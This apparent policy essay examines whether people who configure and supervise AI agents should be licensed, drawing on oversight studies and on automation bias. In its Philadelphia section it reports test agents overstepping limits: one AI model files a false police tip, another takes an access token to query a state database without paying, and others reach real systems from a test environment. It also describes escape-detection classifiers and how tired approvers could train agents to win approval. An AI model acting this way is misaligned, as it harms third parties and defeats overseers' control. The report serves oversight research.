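NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, offers a professional certification in agentic AI for people who build and run agents. Candidates pay $200 and have two hours to answer 60 to 70 questions online, and the certificate lasts two years. Most of the exam covers designing, developing, evaluating and deploying agents, partly with NVIDIA's own products, and only about 5% covers human oversight. The certificate might help an employer choose someone with the technical skill to configure agents, but it gives little evidence of whether that person can supervise them.

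The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sells a certification for people who govern AI, such as lawyers and compliance staff. Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, which laws and standards apply, and how to govern its development and use. The exam costs $799, or $649 for members. Holders renew every two years by completing 20 hours of continuing education and paying a fee, without retaking the exam. Someone who passes should know what Article 26 requires, which would be useful to whoever designs an insurer's oversight arrangements.

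The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, developed its Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate with Northeastern University. The certificate combines a course with an exam and covers the security, risks and governance of AI systems in general.

None of these programmes centres on watching an agent work and catching its mistakes, and there seems to be no published study of whether certificate holders do this better than other people. An employer could sensibly use the certificates to screen applicants or teach vocabulary. But if an insurer told a regulator that its claims supervisors were competent because they had all passed the IAPP exam, the regulator should ask what those supervisors did when they last reviewed a wrongly refused claim.

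### An employer can declare anyone competent

The main weakness of this position is that the organisation judging the supervisor saves money by judging leniently. An insurer with a backlog of claims can give forty temporary workers an hour's training on Monday and record on Tuesday, without lying, that they have the necessary competence, because nobody else has defined the standard. Even an employer with a course available may not require it, as at the FBI, where most of the staff who were able to run face-recognition searches were untrained.

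An organisation can also openly excuse itself from its own rules. The US Department of Homeland Security revised its internal AI policy in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the policy, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a rule with a built-in "off switch" does not count as a rule, and objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

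OMB's memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the training requirement for a specific system, but with more conditions. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm it every year and publish a summary. Since the department's waivers have to be consistent with government-wide policy, these conditions should still apply when it excuses the operators of a high-impact system from training. But the officer works for the agency that benefits from the waiver, and OMB does not have to approve it.

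Defenders of the employer's role can reply that hospitals have the same conflict of interest, since they earn money from the operations they grant surgeons privileges to perform. American law has dealt with this partly by holding hospitals liable for granting privileges carelessly. *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* concerned a patient who suffered permanent damage to a nerve and an artery in a hip operation in 1975. The hospital had granted the surgeon orthopaedic privileges without checking the application. A few enquiries would have revealed that other hospitals had denied or restricted the surgeon's privileges. The jury assigned 80% of the blame to the hospital, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1981.

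Congress requires hospitals to report serious restrictions on a doctor's privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank, so that other hospitals can learn of them. Hospitals must consult it when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. If a hospital doesn't, a court in a malpractice case will presume that it knew what the Data Bank had on the doctor. Accreditation inspectors also examine hospitals' privileging files. A hospital can still make a bad decision, but it is hard to do so without leaving evidence.

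Employers of AI supervisors face much weaker checks. If an insurer dismisses a handler for approving everything the agent proposes, the next insurer has no data bank to consult and may hire the same person to supervise a similar agent. Medicine is also an imperfect test of privileging, because hospitals choose among doctors whom the state has already licensed. Employers privileging AI supervisors often have no prior license to rely on, except in fields like pharmacy, where the supervisor may already be a licensed pharmacist.

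The threat of paying for harm also works better for some harms than others. A patient injured in a botched operation knows which hospital to sue, but someone whose claim an insurer wrongly refuses may never learn that an AI agent made the mistake, or that the supervisor had eight seconds to notice it. If few such people complain, the insurer may save more by spending less on training than it pays in compensation. Fines could fill part of the gap. Once Article 26 applies, national authorities will be able to fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. But they would have to prove that a supervisor lacked the "necessary" competence, which is difficult if the employer never wrote down what competence the job required.

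Audits could make that easier to prove without a national examination. The law could require each deployer to state what its supervisors must be able to do, test them on its own agent, and keep the results with the logs of their decisions. An inspector could then ask for any supervisor's file, check whether the test resembled the work, and send a sample of the supervisor's approved cases to independent experts. The files would make it easy to spot forty temporary workers with an hour's training. This approach would work only if regulators had enough staff and expertise to read the files, and if penalties were larger than what employers save by training people badly.

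## The case that individual skill is the wrong target

An inspector might find that every claims supervisor at an insurer had passed a demanding test on the insurer's own agent and still approved most of its wrongful refusals. Even an excellent supervisor will miss a great deal with twenty seconds per claim and only the agent's own summary to read. People who consider individual skill the wrong target think conditions like these explain most failures of oversight. They want regulators to set rules for the agent's permissions, the information its supervisor sees and the number of decisions per hour, and care much less about whether the supervisor is certified.

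### Why a capable person can miss the error

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply decades of research on automation to AI agents. One of their concerns is that a working agent produces reasoning, plans, commands to other software and messages to other agents, usually faster than anyone can read them. Suppose an insurer's AI agents settle 3,000 claims a day and a person must approve each one. At a minute per claim, that is 50 hours of reading a day, or about seven full-time employees. At twenty seconds per claim, two or three employees can do it. The insurer can save four or five salaries by cutting the time spent on each claim, and the supervisors' training records won't show the change.

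Agents also ask for permission so often that people get into the habit of saying yes, which researchers call approval fatigue. People are more likely to agree with an agent's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

A supervisor often learns what an agent did from the agent's own report, which may misstate what a tool returned or leave out a step that failed. Experience only partly protects supervisors from being misled. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A programming exam would have screened out few, if any, of these people.

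Many supervisors also have a reason to approve an agent's steps, because they want it to finish the job. A claims handler whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has a similar incentive, which a certificate would not remove.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

The paper's more distinctive claim is that supervising an agent erodes the abilities the work requires. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When an automated system takes over the routine work, the operator loses skill through lack of practice and loses track of what is going on, but still has to step in when something rare and difficult happens. An insurance handler who used to decide forty claims a day and now approves an agent's decisions may, after a year, be worse at spotting the one claim in which the agent has misread the policy. If this is right, an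 entry examination tests people before the job has eroded their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agent harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions, and a tired supervisor approves whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training will favour summaries that are easy to skim and discourage questions, and the next version of the agent would be better at getting approved.

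Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Researchers in several fields have long documented fatigue and over-reliance on automation. The evidence that AI use erodes people's thinking is newer and more indirect. It includes brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model and programmers' own accounts of losing focus, but it does not show how much worse trained supervisors get over months of watching an agent. The paper describes the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet demonstrated it in an agent that a company uses.

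One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The three researchers answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how far people can adapt.

### An overseer who cannot see in time

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight have the same problem. Article 14(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this list presupposes that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop or reverse its actions. Agents can work at superhuman speed and in groups, and even their developers only partly understand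 how they reach decisions.

A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it. Someone must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets situations nobody foresaw. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. An insurer can restore yesterday's database, but it cannot take back 3,000 refusal letters or undo a patient's decision to cancel an operation after reading one.

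Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act divides oversight work unevenly. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. On their reading, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to establish complex measures of this kind. The deployer's one explicit oversight duty, in Article 26, is to assign competent people. If this reading is right, the organisation closest to the agent's daily work has a much clearer duty to assign those people than to make their job possible.

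This is a legal analysis, so it does not measure how often overseers fail. It also applies less to agents like Nemo, which waits for a claims employee before any money moves, so a person has time to look at that point. A configurer can often add such a pause, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight costs money and undermines the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

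### Who takes the blame

Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what they require. Green also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

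Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under the same rule, an insurer would have to show that its certified supervisors catch the agent's errors with the screen and time they are given, and could not rely on their certificates as proof.

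In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. The pilots' licences did not protect them from blame. Elish argues that their mistakes dominated accounts of the crash, although automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

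A credential for AI supervisors could worsen the crumple zone by putting a named person's professional standing behind every approval. A licence also exposes its holder to discipline and malpractice claims, as Sharma notes in arguing for licensing. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, engineers decided that whoever seals a design is responsible for all of it. That is fair to someone who could have spent a week checking the drawings, but much less fair to a claims supervisor with twenty seconds per claim. Meanwhile, the insurer could tell a court that it had employed only certified supervisors, and a regulator might let it automate more claims for the same reason.

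If the law lets a supervisor refuse an unsafe quota, protects them from dismissal for doing so and keeps the employer liable, a credential gives the supervisor some power as well as responsibility. Without these protections, it mainly makes the supervisor easier to blame.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A recent failure at the AI company Anthropic provides a practical test of the third position. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several kinds of unintended action that the company's Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies.

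Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

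The configurer's part in this failure is fairly clear. The instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid Claude to submit an ordinary form. A list of permitted actions, unlike a list of forbidden ones, also rules out whatever its writer forgot. An examination could teach and test that principle. According to a summary by PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for software developers (*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, 2026), Anthropic thinks that some of the failures might not have happened if the test instructions had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But it adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training the model and on automatic filters.

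A credential requirement probably would not have changed the instructions. Anthropic built the model, and its staff could presumably pass almost any licensing exam on AI agents, although press accounts do not identify who set up the test. Supporters of credentials could reasonably answer that understanding how a model works does not show that someone can set safe limits for it, just as a brilliant pharmacologist may be unfit to give an anaesthetic. But the exam would then have to test that rather specific skill, including, in this case, whether candidates would think of web forms when setting limits.

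A credential for supervisors would probably have helped even less, because they would have had too many records to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns separate and more serious events, describes how the company searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. At one minute each, those 9.2 million would take a full-time human reader about 77 years, and better training would not have made that workable.

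Another of the October cases happened even though an expert was using the agent. Bot Mutiny reports that during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee.

Nearly all of Anthropic's remedies changed the system. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Without that access, an agent cannot file a police tip, even if its supervisor is tired or badly trained. Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the described actions in testing, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.

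So the incident favours the third position, but only up to a point. The harm was small, and it happened in a test that Anthropic could take offline. A hospital whose agent orders drugs cannot cut the agent off from the pharmacy. If a pharmacist has to approve each order, the pharmacist's ability to recognise a wrong dose matters again.

### Why good design still needs competent people

Somebody has to choose the permissions that contain an agent. The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened because people had mistakenly connected a test environment, built by an outside partner, to the open internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it got into real organisations' systems.

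Somebody also has to respond when a control works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The person who gets the alert must still decide whether it is a false alarm, whether other agents are doing the same thing and whether to shut them down.

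A design that works in one place may also fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small vending business that Claude ran in Anthropic's offices. It lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, but did much better with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator that had approved the design based on its record at Anthropic would still have needed someone at the newspaper to notice that it was failing there.

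Design and skill multiply each other's effects. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a year. Under a poor design, supervisors properly examine only 100 of them. Average supervisors, who recognise 60% of the harmful actions they examine, stop 60, and excellent supervisors, who recognise 90%, stop 90. Under a good design, supervisors properly examine 900, so average ones stop 540 and excellent ones 810. Excellent supervisors therefore stop 30 more harmful actions than average ones under the poor design, and 270 more under the good one. Improving the design while keeping average supervisors stops 480 more. On these numbers, a regulator should fix the design first, and would then have a stronger reason to care about supervisors' skill.

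Mitchell and colleagues also think individual skill matters. Besides better interfaces, breaks and rotation, they want people to practise the underlying work regularly without AI, learn which errors to expect, and recognise when their own attention is failing. They want deployers to assign oversight to people who have the expertise to evaluate the agent's output and don't benefit from approving it, and to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also argue that better tools and logs will not be enough.

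But they leave the training and selection of supervisors to deployers, and do not propose a licence or an outside examination. They also point out that measures such as breaks, rotation and audits keep working when a supervisor's judgement gets worse, which no individual qualification does. Their proposals fit best with a mix of the second and third positions, in which the employer chooses and trains people while rules on design and workload make the job possible.

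### Five questions of fact

The three positions can agree on much of this. Few supporters of credentials think twenty seconds per claim is enough, and few supporters of system rules would let just anyone approve drug orders. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about facts.

1. Which skills make someone good at configuring or supervising an agent? If knowledge of medicine or insurance does most of the work, existing professional licences may already cover much of it. If familiarity with one particular agent matters more, the employer is better placed to test it. And if even the best people miss most errors, the money should go into the system.
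2. Can a test measure those skills? A candidate should get much the same result with different cases and different examiners, and the pass mark should separate people who can do the work from people who cannot.
3. Do people with higher scores prevent more harm at work, when they have the same agent, the same screen and the same workload? FINRA's examination for the developers of trading algorithms has run for years without a published answer.
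4. How long does the skill last? If supervising an agent erodes it within months, a certificate that is valid for five years would mislead the people who rely on it.
5. What would the scheme cost, and whom would it keep out? The bill includes examination fees, time away from work and capable people who never apply. An insurer could spend the same money on a second supervisor and give each claim forty seconds instead of twenty.

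## Which competencies make a good overseer

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to an official list of an overseer's abilities. It covers understanding, interpreting, overriding and stopping a system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also lists staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when it is wrong.

For the supervisor of an insurer's claims agent, the list might mean knowing that the agent often mistakes slow leaks for storm damage, and noticing that the last fifty approvals took three seconds each. It might also mean reading "no matching weather event" as a gap in the data rather than a sign of fraud, and halting the agent without leaving a hundred claims half paid.

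The provider only has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and nobody has to test whether a particular overseer has them. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can hardly verify such abilities from outside. The regulator can see only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained someone, which Bauer considers a poor proxy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the related problem of defining when oversight counts as "effective".

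For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately. This rule addresses human error by adding a second person rather than requiring greater skill.

An examiner with two hours per candidate would need to know which abilities matter most, and the Act does not specify them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this for people who oversee AI agents, and they have mostly studied programmers.

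### Silent faults in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent through six short Python programming tasks. Participants asked the agent to write a function, and it put the code straight into the file. They could then read the code, edit it, try it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in. The researchers told everyone that this check covered only basic functions.

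Each person received two pieces of correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent fault. When the failure was visible, the automatic check failed and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent fault was wrong but passed the check. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ran and produced plausible sums, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the total should have been zero.

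Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults that the researchers could score, or 39%. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend was only just statistically significant. Participants rated their own level, and because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the figures for those two groups come from at most 14 tasks each.

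In a study of 36 people, those who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no more thorough than the others and caught no more faults. With so few people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the result should worry an employer who accepts two years of using agents as proof that someone can supervise them.

Whether people caught a fault depended even more on the fault than on their skill. Nine of twelve people caught the billing error, but only one of twelve noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one booking. An exam that used only billing errors would therefore pass many people who would fail one that used scheduling errors. Even the advanced programmers missed 43% of silent faults, so skill alone would be a weak safeguard against them.

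### Knowledge of the field

Two experiments with doctors also suggest that knowing the work partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

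The two groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct, but one was more than twice as good at resisting wrong ones. A test in which the AI behaves well would therefore have shown little difference between them. The exact figures may not apply in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made an unusually large share of them wrong.

In the other experiment, which Bauer cites as an example of Article 14(4) failing, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break in between. The AI's diagnoses raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But the clinicians made 290 errors with the AI's help, and in 132 of them (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it.

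Specialists in sports medicine were misled by the AI an average of 1.6 times each, trainees in the specialty 3.1 times, and other orthopaedic doctors 4.5 times. But the other orthopaedic doctors also benefited most from the AI, which corrected about 36 errors for each of them. Barring them from using it because they were easier to mislead would have made their diagnoses worse.

These clinicians had good reason to "remain aware" of automation bias, in the words of Article 14(4). Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's errors and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when it reported low confidence. They still made more mistakes on the low-confidence scans. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. An examiner who asks candidates to define automation bias will learn very little about whether they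 can resist it.

Explanations from the AI may not help much either. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment in which clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. They were right in 61.7% of cases. When the model also gave explanations, they were right in 63.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Choosing a check that could prove the agent wrong

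Most of the programmers who missed silent faults had tried to find them. Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed from recordings of screens, messages and test runs what people did in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the person did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the mandatory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
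| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People caught two more faults by other methods, such as reading the code directly. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks that were very unlikely to reveal the fault, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its own work. When people did produce evidence that revealed the fault, they fixed it about three times in four.

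The decisive skill was working out what might be wrong and what evidence would show it. A claims supervisor uses this skill when she looks up whether the policy was in force on the night of the storm, because that check could show that the agent made a mistake. Rereading the agent's summary and finding it convincing is little more than rerunning the supplied example.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) helps explain why people settle for generic checks. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. Besides trusting plans and passing tests, many skimmed the agent's summaries for anything that looked odd. Reading everything takes a long time, particularly because developers often have to review the code again after each correction. A few still insisted on it, including one who approved "every single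 line" because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did.

Some developers also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Such a review is a poor check when the reviewer can't recognise bad code, which is another reason to tie a credential to a particular field.

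People also mistake a sensible plan for a correct result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right figure.

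In the second study, participants judged work that the agent had already finished. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. They did worst with a flowchart of those steps, which made the plan easy to follow but did little to show whether the agent had carried it out properly.

### Confidence, feedback and a run of good results

People's confidence was almost no guide to whether they had caught a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where someone missed a silent fault and a confidence rating was available, the person had rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. After the researchers showed people how their first three solutions had turned out, average confidence on the silent-fault tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

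People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on a five-point scale in the task where they caught the fault. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves low ones. A supervisor's feeling of having checked less carefully than usual is therefore informative, but an employer cannot find its best supervisors by asking them how careful they are.

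The people who succeeded also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those who did not, although some of the difference must be time spent repairing the fault. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably separate the people who caught faults from those who missed them.

A better display can make overconfidence worse. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People recognised wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy was about the same (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the older display.

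The programmers improved with feedback. They resolved 27.8% of silent faults in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their first results. In both rounds they did some extra checking on about nine in ten silent-fault tasks, but they recognised the fault much more often in the second. This is encouraging for training, since the feedback was brief. But the feedback may also have taught them that the study contained traps. One participant said it had, and checked more carefully afterwards. A claims supervisor who spends a month reviewing sound decisions may lose that suspicion.

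Another result suggests that people could lose this vigilance very quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, people did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one. But if a single success does relax people this much, a supervisor whose agent is right 99 times in 100 will be relaxed nearly all the time, whatever their exam score.

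### When experts redo the agent's job

Knowing the field can lead overseers to redo the AI's work instead of supervising it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had graded student tests before. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they could not finish that way and found it frustrating. One psychologist admitted to having "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an ordinary pile of exams.

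Afterwards, the workshop participants thought of better ways to use the time. They could start with unusual answers, tests with full marks or none, and students the AI had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups designed screens with no "accept" button for individual tests, so that nobody would feel obliged to check them one by one. The workshops did not measure whether these methods would find more errors.

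Redoing the work may be the best way to check a single expensive hospital claim, but a supervisor can't redo 3,000 small ones and needs to know which forty to open. Choosing them is a separate skill that years of handling claims one at a time may not teach.

### What configurers do before the agent starts

There is much less evidence about configurers. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed all recognised the need to constrain an agent before it starts, but they put very different amounts of work into doing so. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions and considered it the most important part of the set-up. A third used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives.

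Many also agreed on a plan with the agent in advance and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. This made later review easier and may be one reason they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Those who stepped in halfway found it hard to correct the agent. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and nobody measured whether those who configured carefully had fewer failures than the one who kept the defaults. The interviews show what experienced people consider worth doing. That is a reasonable starting point for writing an exam, but it isn't evidence that the exam would identify the people who configure better.

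### Sensitivity and threshold

So far, the main measure of supervisors has been how many errors they catch. That measure is incomplete, because a supervisor could catch every error by rejecting everything the agent does. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad cases from good ones, from the threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before raising an alarm.

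Imagine that each of the agent's actions gives the supervisor some feeling of suspicion. The feeling is stronger on average for harmful actions than for sound ones, but it varies from case to case. The supervisor raises an alarm whenever it passes a certain level. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful actions and the average for sound ones. The threshold is how far the alarm level lies above the average for sound actions. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, both can be calculated from what the supervisor does:

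sensitivity = ln(hits / misses) − ln(false alarms / correct rejections)

threshold = −ln(false alarms / correct rejections)

Hits are the share of harmful actions that the supervisor stops, and misses are the share they let through. False alarms are the share of sound actions that the supervisor stops, and correct rejections are the share they let through. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. A supervisor who stops harmful and sound actions at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, however many actions they stop.

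In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners had a hit rate of 16.7% and advanced programmers had a hit rate of 57.1%. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so suppose it was 5% for both groups.

Beginner: ln(0.167 / 0.833) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −1.61 + 2.94 ≈ 1.3

Advanced: ln(0.571 / 0.429) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 0.29 + 2.94 ≈ 3.2

The beginner and the advanced supervisor both have a threshold of about 2.9. Suppose each supervises an agent that takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The last row of the table shows what happens if the beginner lowers the threshold enough to catch as many harmful actions as the advanced supervisor does.

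| Supervisor | Sensitivity | Threshold | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Sound actions stopped (of 990) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 50 | 3% |
| Advanced | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 50 | 10% |
| Beginner who raises alarms more readily | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 257 | 2% |

Even the advanced supervisor raises nine false alarms for every correct one, because harmful actions are so rare. A manager who saw only the alarms might think this supervisor was being difficult. The beginner can stop as many harmful actions, but only by delaying 257 sound ones, each of which, for an insurer, is a family waiting for money.

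A change in the hit rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has become more skilled. The programmers' improvement between rounds may reflect better judgement, greater suspicion, or both. Similarly, the fall from 50% to 9.1% after one correct task could come entirely from a higher threshold for flagging code. If someone with a 5% false-alarm rate became more trusting but no worse at telling good code from bad, their hit rate could fall by that much while their false-alarm rate dropped to about 0.5%.

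Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did record how often people rejected correct work. With the flowchart, people recognised 39% of wrong answers and failed to accept 8% of correct ones. With a written summary that cited its evidence, they recognised 52% and failed to accept 17%. People caught more wrong answers with the written summary, but the formula gives it a sensitivity of 1.7, against 2.0 for the flowchart. Each false-alarm rate rests on only 12 judgements, so one mistake more or fewer could reverse the order. A credible examination would need many more sound cases than that, mixed in with the faulty ones.

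An examination should mainly measure sensitivity, meaning how well a supervisor can tell an agent's mistakes from its correct decisions, because the right threshold for raising an alarm depends on the work. An insurer should want more alarms when a mistake could deny someone an operation than when the claim is for a fridge of spoiled food. The deployer can also change a supervisor's threshold without retraining them, for example by paying a bonus for each claim closed.

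### Competence, authority and workload

Effective oversight requires understanding and the power to intervene, as discussed earlier. Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and others, who add that supervisors must also be able to control their own conduct and intend to do the job properly. Both conditions depend partly on the person, but even a conscientious supervisor may lose concentration after seven hours of approvals.

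Several abilities in Article 14(4) combine these conditions. To stop an agent, a supervisor must recognise that it has gone wrong, have a working stop button, and be confident that a manager will not punish them for a false alarm. An examiner can stage a runaway agent and see whether the candidate halts it, but this does not show whether the button works at the candidate's workplace or how the manager there would treat a false alarm. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate the knowledge, skills and motivation of oversight staff from the technology and from organisational matters such as time, resources and clear responsibilities.

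The ranking below therefore covers only competence, and assumes the person has the authority to act and enough time to check the agent's work. Abilities with the best evidence come first. "Tested" means researchers have compared the ability with errors caught. "Inferred" means incidents or related experiments suggest the ability matters, and "untested" means only argument supports it.

For configurers:

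1. Limiting permissions (inferred). Anthropic's agent could send a false tip to the Philadelphia police because nobody had ruled out ordinary web forms. No study has compared good and bad configurers on this.
2. Placing approval points (inferred). If people relax after a run of good results, a few well-chosen stops should work better than hundreds of routine ones. Whether some people are consistently better at choosing them is unknown.
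3. Planning reversal (untested). Someone should decide before launch how to undo the agent's actions, and which actions it must not take alone because nobody can undo them. The argument is strong, but these studies did not examine the skill.

For supervisors:

1. Domain knowledge (tested). More skilled programmers, more experienced radiologists and specialist knee doctors all resisted an AI's errors better than their colleagues did. The researchers compared people who already differed in experience, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A licence in medicine or insurance may already certify much of this knowledge, provided the job does not erode it.
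2. Choosing a diagnostic check (tested, in one experiment). Most of the programmers who missed a silent fault never made a check that could have revealed it. A staged case could measure this directly, but nobody has yet shown that teaching it separately reduces errors.
3. Knowing the agent's typical failures (inferred). Programmers improved after seeing their own mistakes, yet general experience with agents did not help, and warnings did not fully protect the knee doctors. The useful knowledge is probably specific to one agent and one kind of work, so the employer is best placed to teach and test it.
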